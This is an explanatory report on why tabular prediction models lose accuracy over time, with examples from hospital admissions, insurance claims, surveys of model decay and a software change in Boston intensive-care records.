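# How prediction models hold up over time: decay, the pandemic shock and the features that stay stable

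## What it means for a prediction model to decay

A prediction model uses recorded facts to estimate an unknown outcome, such as whether a patient will die, whether a borrower will default or how much of a product a shop will sell. Many of these models use tabular data, in which each row describes one case and each column holds one kind of value, such as age, income or a laboratory result. Developers fit the models to past cases, and organisations then apply them to new ones, often for years. If the new cases differ from the old, the predictions can get worse even though the model has not changed. Practitioners call this model decay, model drift or performance drift.

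*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that estimated the chance that an adult arriving at the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital in England would be admitted to a ward. The model's inputs, called features, were age, mode of arrival, the patient's complaint, any vital signs that staff recorded at triage (the first sorting of patients by urgency) and conditions from earlier visits. The outcome, admitted or discharged, is called the label. Training means adjusting the model until its outputs fit the known labels of past cases, here 40,309 attendances from April 2019 onwards. Deployment would mean running the trained model at the triage desk on patients whose outcomes nobody yet knows. The researchers simulated deployment by testing the model on later records, using 37,367 attendances from before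 the pandemic and 4,726 from its first weeks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.856 before the pandemic and 0.826 during it.

### Three things that can change

Let x stand for the features of a case and y for its outcome. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

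The factor p(x) is the mix of patients who arrive. The factor p(y|x) is the chance of admission for a patient with given features, which the model estimates.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x). In a hypothetical hospital, 80% of patients walk in and 20% come by ambulance, and doctors admit 20% of the walk-ins and 60% of the ambulance cases. The overall admission rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 28%. If people with minor injuries start staying at home and walk-ins fall to half of all arrivals, the admission rate rises to 40%, although doctors treat any given patient as before. A model that had the right rate for each group remains correct, but it may still perform worse overall if the new mix contains more patients of a kind it always predicted poorly.

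Label shift is a change in p(y), the overall frequency of the outcome, so the invented hospital has also had a label shift as a by-product. Many statisticians reserve the term for a stricter case, in which p(y) changes but p(x|y) stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines this case as prior probability shift. More patients need a bed, but those who do have the same mix of characteristics as before. Under Bayes' theorem, the correction is then to multiply the odds in every prediction by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. When the admission rate goes from 28% to 40%, the overall odds go from 0.39 to 0.67, a factor of 1.71, and a predicted chance of 20% should become 30%. In the walk-in example the admission rate rose by the same amount, but 20% was still the right figure for a walk-in and the correction would have made it wrong, so a hospital cannot choose the right repair from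 a rise in the outcome rate alone.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that patients with the same features now have different outcomes. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, found a clear case among patients of an insurer in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In 2019 the share of all patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 0.52% to 0.35%. Among patients with congestive heart failure it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. A model from the year before would still have used heart failure as a strong predictor of a consultation. According to *Shift Happens*, concept shift is generally hard to adapt to because the relation between features and outcomes has changed in an unknown way.

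*Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (Cai and Ye, 2025) adds changes in the set of possible features and labels to the usual three kinds of shift. It also points out that the meaning of a fixed value can change. As wages rise, for example, the same salary stops marking a high earner. In Southampton, the hospital eventually added "COVID-19" to its list of complaints, a category that a model from 2019 would not include. Changes in record-keeping can affect labels too. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in the insurance data switched formulas for estimating kidney function, which moved low results from one code to another. After Ji and colleagues merged six such outcomes into one, the 2017 and 2018 models performed about equally well on 2018 data.

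Terminology in this field is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates the competing names, which for a change in p(y|x) alone include real concept drift, conditional shift, permanent drift and population drift. Some writers use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, and Duckworth and colleagues use "data drift" for what this report calls covariate shift.

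### Drift, seasons and breaks

Shifts also differ in pace. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes four patterns. In gradual drift, old and new behaviour coexist for a while as the new slowly takes over, as when customers' tastes change. Incremental drift passes through many small intermediate states with no clear boundary; the paper's example is a slow change in climate that affects crops. Recurrent drift brings back an earlier state, as holiday shopping does every December. Sudden drift replaces one state with another at a particular moment, and the paper's examples include the COVID-19 pandemic. Economists have long called such an abrupt change a structural break, meaning that the process generating the data changes and coefficients fitted before the break no longer hold.

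The pace of change matters because it determines whether past data are useful for predicting the future. Developers can prepare for seasonal changes by training on a full year or more of data, and they can follow a slow drift by retraining now and then. For a structural break, the old records may hold no example of the new state, and the first useful data arrive only after the damage has begun. These patterns are harder to tell apart as they unfold than their definitions suggest. In Southampton, researchers tracked how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions from week to week. The contribution of respiration rate peaked from December 2019, probably because of influenza, and again in March 2020 with the new virus. The two peaks looked similar, although the first was seasonal and the second was a structural break.

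A pandemic can produce all three kinds of shift together because it affects patients, illness and hospitals at the same time. In Southampton, walk-ins and injuries fell and the average patient was older, which is covariate shift. The admission rate jumped, which is label shift. Staff also changed their procedures and took vital signs from a larger share of patients, which can cause concept shift by changing how the same recorded data relate to the chance of admission. For example, in the 2020 insurance data, claims for diabetes and high blood pressure fell while prescriptions of the standard drugs for both rose. People were as ill as before but saw their doctors less, so the absence of a recent claim became weaker evidence of good health. Duckworth and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally detect concept shift or tell how much of the fall from 0.856 to 0.826 came from it and how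 much from the new mix of patients.

### Ranking well and being right

The Southampton scores measure discrimination, which is how well a model ranks cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition. Across all possible pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, it is the share in which the model gave the higher probability to the patient who had it. This share is called the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Calibration is a separate property, which is whether the predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. If they do, about 30% of all patients who get a 30% prediction are admitted.

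A model can rank patients perfectly and still give every one of them the wrong probability. Suppose a model gives 20 patients a 0.80 probability of admission and another 80 a probability of 0.05, and the hospital admits all of the 20 and none of the 80. In all 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one admitted and one non-admitted patient, the admitted patient has the higher probability, so the AUROC is 1. Yet the probabilities should have been 1 for the 20 and 0 for the 80. Dividing every prediction by ten, to 0.08 and 0.005, keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is still 1. But a manager who adds up the probabilities to plan beds now expects 2 admissions and gets 20.

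The simplest check on calibration is the ratio of observed to expected cases, which rises from 1 to 10 in this example. The ratio was exactly 1 before the division, because 20 × 0.80 + 80 × 0.05 = 20, even though the individual probabilities were wrong. The expected calibration error is more likely to detect such errors. It is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency across groups of patients with similar predictions, weighted by group size. Here it rises from 0.08 to about 0.19.

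Discrimination and calibration can move in opposite directions in real data too. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained an admission model on 2016 and 2017 attendances at a hospital for adults and children in the Perth area of Western Australia. They then applied it unchanged to records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 on the original data to an average of 0.875 over those six years, which on its own would have suggested that the model was improving. But its expected calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and a bed forecast based on its predictions, almost exact at the start, would have been off by an average of 7.4 beds a day.

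Some scores also change because the outcome has become more or less common. During the pandemic weeks, the Southampton model's average precision rose while its AUROC fell. Precision is the share of predicted admissions that are correct, and it rises almost automatically when a larger share of arriving patients is admitted. Researchers who compare a model's performance at two dates therefore prefer to measure ranking with the AUROC, which depends much less on the outcome rate, and report calibration alongside it.

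### Two ways to measure decay

Suppose a hospital has an old model and records from two periods. Let S(model, data) be the score of a model on a set of data, with higher values better. The obvious measure of decay follows the old model from one period to the next:

fall = S(old model, old data) − S(old model, new data)

Ji and colleagues argue for a different comparison. They train a second model on recent data and let both models predict the same recent cases, which neither has seen in training:

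loss from staleness = S(new model, new data) − S(old model, new data)

They count a prediction task as affected by temporal shift when the loss from staleness, S(new model, new data) − S(old model, new data), is above zero, and they test whether it is larger than chance would produce. They use this difference because a hospital needs to decide whether to replace its model, and the difference is the gain from doing so. The rest of the old model's fall in performance is S(old model, old data) − S(new model, new data). A new model would suffer this drop too, because the cases themselves have become harder to predict.

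In an invented example, a model from 2019 has an AUROC of 0.85 on 2019 patients and 0.80 on 2022 patients, a fall of 0.05. The hospital trains a new model on 2022 data, and it reaches 0.82 on other 2022 patients. Staleness therefore accounts for 0.82 − 0.80 = 0.02 of the fall, and the remaining 0.03 arises because outcomes are harder to predict in the 2022 patients. Retraining will recover the 0.02, but recovering the 0.03 would require better features or a better kind of model.

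The share of a model's fall in score that comes from staleness varies widely. For new diagnoses of headache, the 2019 model of Ji and colleagues scored 0.6377 on 2019 data and 0.6160 on 2020 data, while a 2020 model scored 0.6335 on the 2020 data. Staleness therefore accounted for 0.0175 of the 0.0217 fall. The split was similar for a model of high medical costs in the United States. *Who Became Financially Vulnerable After COVID-19?* (2026) reports scores of 0.863 within 2019, 0.862 within 2021 and 0.846 for the 2019 model on 2021 data. For high prothrombin time, a sign of slow blood clotting, the 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but its replacement did no better in 2018, so an update would not have helped. For colonoscopies, the 2019 model ranked patients better in 2020 than in 2019, so the first formula shows no decay, but a fresh model still beat it by a wide margin in 2020.

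The Perth case is similar to the colonoscopy one. The old model's score rose by 0.015, but versions retrained every three or six months averaged 0.892 and 0.893, about 0.017 higher than the old model. Part of that gap may be due to the amount of data rather than its age, because the retrained models used all earlier records as well as the newer ones.

Performance can also fall when people change where they use a model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In the model's first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 that figure rose to 136. The centre had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and the figure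 for the original group was 22.

Comparing an old model with a fresh one requires enough recent cases with known outcomes to train the fresh one. With too few, the fresh model will perform poorly and make the old one look sound. The old-model comparison needs less data and can detect changes sooner. The result of the fresh-model comparison also depends on the features and the type of model. When Ji and colleagues gave their headache models 365 days of patient history instead of 30, the stale 2019 model scored 0.6777 on 2020 data. That was well above the fresh model with 30 days of history, but 0.0138 below the fresh model with 365 days. A stale model can therefore still be the best one available, because loss from staleness is measured against a fresh version of the same design.

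Staleness is also distinct from model age, the time since the model's last training. *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2022) measures age in time points, so a model trained on data up to time 6 has an age of two time points when it predicts cases from time 8. A model may age without losing performance if its setting is stable, but in March 2020 a model's performance could drop sharply within a week.

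Neither formula gives the cause of a loss. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, keep the model fixed and divide the rise in its average error into three parts. They first construct a shared population, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both the old and the new data. In practice they train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and the cases that it cannot place with confidence count as shared. If R_old(x) is the model's average error on cases with features x under the old relation between features and outcome, and R_new(x) the same under the new relation, then the rise in error is the sum of:

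- the average of R_old over the shared population, minus its average over the old population
- the average of R_new − R_old over the shared population
- the average of R_new over the new population, minus its average over the shared population

The top line is large when hard but familiar cases have become more frequent, and giving such cases more weight in training may help. The middle line measures concept shift, which calls for new labels or other features. The bottom line measures the performance lost on cases that were rare or absent in training, and the remedy is to collect such cases and retrain. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a simpler division into covariate shift and outcome shift, and searches for subgroups in which either is large, since an average can hide a group that has fared much worse. Reweighting does not always help. Ji and colleagues tried it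 on the headache model, giving more weight to 2019 patients who resembled those of 2020, and the model scored 0.6108 on 2020 data, lower than with no correction.

### Why a random split hides decay

Developers hold back part of their data as a test set, and how they choose that part determines whether the test can reveal decay. In a random split, they set aside a random share of all rows, such as a fifth. If the data run from 2016 to 2023, both the training set and the test set then contain patients from every month of those years. A structural break in 2020 has little effect on test performance, because the model has already trained on thousands of cases from after the break. In a time-based split, all test cases are later than all training cases, as they will be in deployment.

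A random split raises test scores most when neighbouring rows are nearly identical. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) uses data from a Canadian Coast Guard ship whose instruments take a reading every second. After a random split, almost every test row has its neighbours in time in the training set, so the model only has to fill small gaps. Training and test scores stayed close for all six models under random splits. They diverged sharply for the models built from many decision trees when the earliest 80% of records were used for training and the last 20% for testing. The close scores under random splits, though usually taken as a sign that a model isn't overfitted, were therefore no evidence that those models would hold up on later data.

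Zhou and colleagues compared random splits with splits by date on medical data from five sources, including cancer registries and COVID-19 records. For each past date, they trained models on the data available by then and tested them on all later data. The score from a random split over the whole period was usually higher than that of any model developers could have deployed by the date in question.

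A random split is appropriate for some prediction tasks. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, gives the example of two people who use the same table of card transactions. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions so that investigators can follow it up. Her unlabelled cases come from the same period as her labelled ones, so a random split gives her a fair estimate, while a time-based split would make her model look worse than it is. Bob wants to stop fraud in new transactions as they happen. He needs a time-based split because a random one would overstate the performance of models that exploit information from the test period.

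How much a random split overstates a model's performance depends on the period after the cut. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tests three models that predict whether people will click on an ad. With one starting date, the AUROC under a random split was about 0.014 higher than on the nearest later day, and the calibration error was 26% to 45% lower. With a second starting date, the AUROC differed by less than 0.001 for all three models. A developer who tried only the second date would have found no decay in ranking. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeat the evaluation from every date the data allow.

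## How common decay is: two surveys that disagree

Single cases show that models can decay, but not how often they do. Two groups have each tried to measure this by running one test on many prediction problems. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found decay in 91% of their model and dataset combinations. Ji and colleagues, whose insurance data supplied several of the examples above, found it in 9.7% of their prediction tasks, or in 93.0% if a shift in one subgroup of patients is enough to count.

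### Ageing curves for 128 pairs

Vela and colleagues used 32 datasets from four industries. Fifteen concerned departure delays at US airports, eleven the next day's closing share price of a large US company, four the delays before examinations at a hospital's outpatient facilities, and two the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel. They fitted four types of model to each dataset, for a total of 128 pairs. The models were ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients), a random forest (an average of many decision trees), XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it) and a neural network. They left out datasets with gaps or with abrupt changes in the target (the quantity to be predicted) because they wanted to study how models age in stable conditions. They also required each model to explain 70% to 90% of the target's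 variance (an R² of 0.7 to 0.9) when trained.

For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation drew a random launch date t0 and a random model age dT, and trained the model on the year of data before t0. It then measured the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between predicted and actual values, once around the launch date and once dT days later. The result is a ratio:

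E_rel(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was at launch, and a ratio of 2 means its squared error has doubled. The maximum model age was half the dataset's time span, or about five years for the Basel weather data. The researchers plotted the ratios against model age and drew curves for the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile.

In the gradual pattern, the ratio rises no faster than a straight line and sometimes falls back. In the explosive pattern, a model stays accurate for a long time (a year in one case) and then fails quickly. Other pairs became less predictable. Their median error stayed moderate, but the 25th and 75th percentiles moved apart, so a typical deployment still looked sound while some others got much worse. Some errors also rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, even for flight and clinic delays, where the raw data had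 no visible seasons. For one weather model, training on three months of data instead of a year made this cycle stronger and its peaks higher.

Vela and colleagues counted 91% of the pairs as degraded, which is 116 or 117 of the 128, but they don't state the rule they used. They give no threshold for the ratio, no age at which it applies and no significance test, and they don't say which of the three curves they used. They define an accurate model as one with a ratio below 2, but only for a chart of how long models stay accurate on two sample datasets. The choice of rule could change the result a lot. The 75th percentile lies above 1 even for a model that never ages, because chance alone makes the later error larger than the earlier one in about half of all simulations. Requiring the error to double would be stricter, but a doubling is not always alarming. With an R² of 0.9, the error is 10%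 of the target's variance, so a doubling lowers R² to 0.8, which would still have met the entry requirement. If R² starts at 0.7, a doubling lowers it to 0.4.

People soon quoted the percentage without these conditions. NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software, titled a 2023 blog post *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time*, which applies the figure to machine learning models in general.

Víquez Segura (2023), in *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift*, adapted the ageing test to weekly avocado sales in the United States and daily taxi demand in New York, and again found that different types of model aged differently. The thesis at least has an explicit rule for a good start, which is that a simulation counts only if the model's average percentage error on its first test is below a set limit, such as 10%. But some models pass that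 test partly through luck that doesn't carry over to later data, so the average error of the selected models would rise even if nothing had changed.

### The same test 1,010 times

Ji and colleagues took 242 yes-or-no outcomes from the records of more than 1.6 million insured people: first diagnoses of 100 conditions, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of procedures. Their models used over 15,000 features from the past 30 days to predict whether an outcome would occur in the next three months. A task is one outcome in one year, compared with the year before. Each laboratory result or procedure group has five tasks, one for each year from 2016 to 2020. Each diagnosis has only three, because the researchers needed extra years of history to be sure that it was new. The total is 142 × 5 + 100 × 3 = 1,010 tasks.

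For each task, they measure the loss from staleness as the difference in AUROC between two logistic regressions, one trained on the year in question and one on the year before. They count a task as unshifted without running the formal test if fewer than 25 patients in the validation data (records set aside for such checks) had the outcome, if the task's models rank patients no better than chance, or if the new model is not clearly better on the validation data.

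A permutation test on the held-out test data then checks whether the difference could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, it would not matter which one made which prediction. The researchers therefore convert the predictions to ranks, which puts both models on one scale, and randomly decide for each patient whether to swap the two models' ranks. They swap all of a patient's records together because each patient has about 34 monthly records, which resemble one another. They shuffle the ranks this way 2,000 times and recalculate the difference each time. If m of the shuffled versions give a larger difference than the real one, the p-value is (1 + m)/2001.

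With hundreds of tests, some p-values will be small by chance. Ji and colleagues control for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th value is no more than 5% × k divided by the number of tests, and count the first k tasks as shifted. The expected share of false discoveries among those tasks is then at most 5%. They then discard differences of 0.01 AUROC or less as too small to matter in practice.

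Of the 1,010 tasks, 98 passed, and most of them were in 2020:

| Type of outcome | Shifted tasks, 2016–2019 | Shifted tasks, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnoses | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 33 of 100 (33.0%) |
| Procedures | 2 of 168 (1.2%) | 10 of 42 (23.8%) |
| Abnormal laboratory results | 32 of 400 (8.0%) | 19 of 100 (19.0%) |
| All | 36 of 768 (4.7%) | 62 of 242 (25.6%) |

The overall 9.7% is an average of quiet years and one very unusual year. Before the pandemic, diagnoses and procedures hardly ever shifted, and some of the laboratory shifts came from changes in how laboratories recorded their results. One of the two procedure shifts was a drop in inpatient consultations in 2019. The drop was steeper among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and Ji and colleagues attribute it to new payment rules.

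### Subgroups found with the help of the outcome

The 93.0% figure comes from an extra step between training and testing. For every case in the newer year, the researchers record whether the old model's prediction was further from the actual outcome than the new model's. They then train a decision tree to predict this from the patient's features and outcome, and run the permutation test only on the cases that the tree selects. They include the outcome because it can help define the affected group. For example, if cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50, an old model will miss the cancers that doctors now find between those ages, so the affected group is people aged 45 to 50 with a cancer diagnosis.

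But a search of this kind can find a subgroup where the old model looks worse even though nothing has shifted. Suppose patients of type A and type B both have an 11% chance of some outcome in both years. Because of random differences in the training data, the old model predicts 10% for type A and 12% for type B, and the new model predicts the reverse. Neither model is better overall, but the old one is further from the truth for A patients who have the outcome and B patients who do not. In a subgroup made up of just these patients, the new model gives 12% to everyone with the outcome and 10% to everyone without it, so its AUROC is 1. The old model does the opposite, so its AUROC is 0. Testing on held-out data does not prevent this, because the rule "A with the outcome or B without it" selects the same kind of cases among new patients.

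Ji and colleagues tested for noise on one outcome. The differences in loss between models from adjacent years varied more than those between two models trained on different parts of the same year, so noise alone does not explain them. This comparison does not show how often the full search would report a subgroup in data without any shift. The result also depends on the search method. On the 15 tasks for the five most common diagnoses, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees each found 14 shifted subgroups, while logistic regression and random forests found none. The researchers chose decision trees because they found as many as any other method and were simpler than boosted trees. The 93.0% is therefore weak evidence that nearly every task contains patients for whom the old model has become worse.

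A hospital could not act on such a subgroup when it makes a prediction, because membership depends on an outcome that has not happened yet. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* defines subgroups by features alone. Analysts choose a minimum group size and a tolerance, then test whether the average loss of one fixed model has risen by more than the tolerance in any group of at least that size. In the invented example, the old model's average loss did not change between the two years for either type A or type B, so there would be no such group for the test to detect.

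### Why 91% and 9.7% can both be right

Vela and colleagues follow an old model through time, so their ratio includes more than staleness. This can greatly change how large the decay appears. In a comparison of fraud detectors, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that the F1 score of unchanged detectors, which combines precision with the share of frauds caught, fell by 24% to 30% over four successive test periods. Retrained detectors also declined, and scored only 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the unchanged ones. But this difference in definition cannot explain the gap between the two surveys. When Ji and colleagues also ran the old-model comparison on their own data, it flagged 72 tasks (7.1%), compared with 98 for the fresh-model comparison. Only 37 tasks were flagged by both, so the definition changed which tasks were flagged much more than how many.

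Part of the disagreement also comes from how the surveys count. Vela and colleagues count each pair of model and dataset once, over all model ages, while Ji and colleagues count every outcome again each year. Ji and colleagues' lists of shifted tasks contain 75 different outcomes, so 31% of the 242 outcomes shifted in at least one year.

Longer gaps between training and use also make decay more likely to show up. If a model loses 0.004 of AUROC a year, no annual comparison will exceed the threshold of 0.01, but after five years the loss is 0.02. A single break in the data also affects a much larger share of long gaps than short ones. In ten years of data with a break in the middle, only one of the nine year-on-year comparisons spans it, but every simulated deployment does by the maximum age of five years. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton,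 2023) describes such a break in US cancer registries. Many models of lung cancer survival relied on codes for the extent of the disease that the registries introduced in 1988 and removed in 2003, when the AUROC of several models dropped sharply. But long gaps don't always bring decay. For patients on the US waiting list for a liver transplant, AUROC stayed roughly level from 2005 to 2017.

The surveys also use different scores, AUROC in one and squared error in the other. If a model has an MSE of 4 and no bias, and all its predictions then become 2 units too low, the MSE rises to 4 + 2² = 8 and E_rel reaches 2. The order of the cases, which is all that AUROC measures, stays the same. Something similar happened in the insurance data in 2016. Among patients who had recently left a nursing facility, the share who received nursing care in the next three months rose from 16% to 55%. A calibrated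 model from 2015 would have given them far too low a probability, yet the old model's AUROC in 2016 was 0.931 against 0.944 for the new one, a loss only just above the threshold. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a slower case, a 2016 model that predicts severe tooth loss from US health surveys. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen from 0.864 to 0.850, while the ratio of observed to expected cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, so it predicted about 27% too many cases.

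Finally, some of Vela's targets can leave the range seen in training, which a yes-or-no outcome cannot do. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, show why this defeats a random forest. Its prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes y_1, …, y_n in the training data, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so that

min(y_1, …, y_n) ≤ prediction ≤ max(y_1, …, y_n)

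Corn yields in Iowa, for instance, have grown over the decades with better seed and technology, but a random forest cannot forecast a yield higher than any in its training data. For 2015, its error was slightly more than 10% above that of ordinary linear regression. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) describes the same problem in XGBoost, which has no information about values outside the training range and so relies on the nearest training cases. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) works around the problem by using the trees to set the parameters of a forecasting model instead of predicting the value directly.

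Share prices often leave their range of the past year. Suppose a share traded between $80 and $100 in the training year and a random forest predicted its price with an MSE of 4. As long as the price stays in that range, the model may remain as accurate as it was. At $110, its error is at least $10, so its squared error is at least 25 times the original MSE. At $130, it is at least 225 times. That resembles the explosive pattern, which Vela and colleagues found in data with "very moderate and predictable growth". Shares make up only 44 of the 128 pairs, though, and even if all 44 degraded, at least 72 of the other 84 (86%) did too. Neither team applied its test to the other's data, so we don't know how much of the gap each difference explains.

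### Can there be decay without drift?

Vela and colleagues treat temporal degradation as distinct from data drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. They point out that some models stayed accurate for years although their data drifted. On the same weather dataset, a neural network failed after a year while ridge regression stayed accurate. They also argue that random launch dates minimise the influence of drift.

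The claim cannot be literally true, because a fixed model cannot get worse on average unless the data change. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* attributes any change in a fixed model's average loss to covariate shift, concept shift or both. Random launch dates do not remove these shifts, because a model tested three years after launch faces three years of drift whether it was launched in 2012 or 2014. Choosing calm datasets excluded abrupt changes in the target, but not slow trends or changes in the relation between features and target.

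Some of the rise in error may reflect short-lived differences between periods. Wet weather or airport congestion can persist for a while, so data from just after the training year resemble the training data more than data from three years later do. This makes the error at launch unusually low, and the ratio of later error to launch error then rises with the model's age even if the process has no long-term trend.

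A weaker version of the claim is well supported. The amount of drift does not determine the amount of decay, because the type of model matters too. Zhou and colleagues found that neural networks and boosted trees ranked patients with colon and lung cancer better than logistic regression for about four years after training, but eventually ranked them worse. A model can also rank patients as well as before despite drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports that, in a register of intensive care patients in Silesia, Poland, the association with death changed for 15 of 37 factors between 2010 and 2020, after adjustment for the others. A model built on earlier patients ranked later ones equally well because the changes partly offset each other, but it came to predict too many deaths.

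Monitoring only a model's inputs will therefore set off alarms for harmless drift, and it can miss harmful changes. In the nursing care example, recent discharges from a nursing facility made up 0.04% of the records in both 2015 and 2016, so a check on how often that feature occurred would have found no change, even though the outcome rate among those patients more than tripled. Vela and colleagues recommend measuring the model's actual error as often as possible.

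## Intensive care records in Boston: a software change and the features that kept working

The two surveys identify a cause for only a few of the shifts they count. The intensive care records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston contain a large shift with a known cause and date. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record-keeping software, CareVue, with MetaVision, and every bedside measurement got a new code number. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045, so a model that relied on item 211 no longer received heart rate data.

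In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured how this affected predictions. They used MIMIC-III, a public database of the hospital's intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012. Many researchers had already built models on it, but to protect privacy, the curators hide the year of care in the public version by shifting each patient's dates by a random offset to between 2100 and 2200. Users can follow a patient from day to day, but they cannot train a model on early years and test it on later ones. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years under a special data agreement.

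### Four ways to present the same patients

The researchers kept each patient's first intensive care stay if the patient was over 15 and stayed at least 36 hours, which left 21,877 stays. From the first 24 hours of data, their models predicted whether the patient would die in the unit (7.4% did) and whether the stay would last more than three days (47.1% did). The features were seven demographic values and hourly averages of 181 vital signs and laboratory results. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing, because staff take most measurements only now and then. The researchers filled gaps with the last recorded value and added two features for each measurement, one for whether staff had taken it that hour and one for the time since the last reading.

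They compared four representations, meaning ways of turning the measurements into features:

- Raw codes give each item number its own feature. Heart rate takes up two columns, one of them empty before the software change and the other empty after it.
- Principal component analysis replaces the 181 × 3 = 543 numbers for each hour with 68 weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much of the variation in the training data as possible.
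- Automatic concept matching uses the written description of each item to link it to entries in a large medical vocabulary, the Unified Medical Language System. Items with the same entry share a feature.
- Clinical concepts are groups that experts made by hand. They sorted the 181 items into 68 groups, converted each group to one unit and averaged the values. White blood cell count, for example, combines items 861, 1127 and 1542 from the old software with item 220546 from the new.

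A little notation shows what a good grouping has to do. Let z be a patient's actual condition, and let r_old(z) and r_new(z) be the records of it in the two systems. The software change replaces r_old with r_new but leaves p(y|z), the chance of the outcome given the patient's condition, as it was. A grouping g protects a model from the change if

g(r_old(z)) = g(r_new(z)) for every patient.

The old system records a heart rate of 110 under item 211, and the new one records it under item 220045. In each system the other item's column is empty, so the average of the available values is 110 in both.

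Nestor and colleagues tested each representation with logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks for sequences, LSTM and GRU-D. They left out GRU-D for principal components because it is designed for data with gaps and the components have none. They also varied the training data. In one regime they trained only once, on data from 2001 and 2002. In the others they retrained every year, on either the previous year alone or all previous years.

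### How far the models fell

The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from 2003, the first test year, to any later year. All models in it were retrained each year on the full history.

| Model | Death, raw codes | Death, clinical concepts | Long stay, raw codes | Long stay, clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | none |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
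| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | none |

The random forest's fall of 0.29 is enough to make a good model barely better than guessing, and yearly retraining did not prevent it. The falls for long stays are smaller partly because those models scored lower to begin with. The random forest averaged only 0.67 on that task with raw codes.

Clinical concepts also raised average performance. Across all test years, the random forest's AUROC for death rose from 0.76 with raw codes to 0.85 with concepts, and logistic regression's rose from 0.64 to 0.81. Drift doesn't explain all of this gain, since concepts also raised logistic regression's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 under a random split. This may be because merging duplicate items leaves fewer gaps and fewer columns to fit.

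The automatic methods helped much less. Principal components performed worse than raw codes throughout. This is unsurprising, since a column that is empty in the training data has no variation and so gets no weight in the components. Concept matching helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat but did not help the random forest or the LSTM recover.

Models that used grouped features still needed retraining. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues trained a random forest on the clinical concepts of 1,982 patients from 2001 and 2002 and applied it to patients from 2012 in *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018), an earlier version of the work. It scored 0.744, about 0.1 below the average of the yearly retrained forests in the 2019 paper. Some of that gap reflects the smaller size of the training set rather than the age of the data. The 2018 paper also tested single features. The Glasgow coma scale,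 a bedside score of how well a patient can open their eyes, speak and move, kept an AUROC above 0.77 on its own for as long as the records contained it.

### Why retraining on the full history was slow to help

Just after the software change, a random forest that uses raw codes has been trained only on data from the old system. The columns for the new codes are empty in that data, so none of its trees can use them. The new patients have no values in the old columns, so the forest treats them like old patients who had no readings taken and has little basis for ranking one above another.

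A year later, relatively few patients in the training data have the new codes. The 21,877 stays average about 1,800 a year, with about 135 deaths. If the years were of equal size, the first full year of new records would make up about an eighth of the history. Nothing in the data links items 211 and 220045 as the same measurement, so the forest has to learn what each new column means from those 135 or so deaths. It also chooses splits that fit the whole training set. A split on the old heart rate column separates most of the training patients and a split on the new one only about an eighth, so the trees will keep using the old column, although no future patient will have a value in it.

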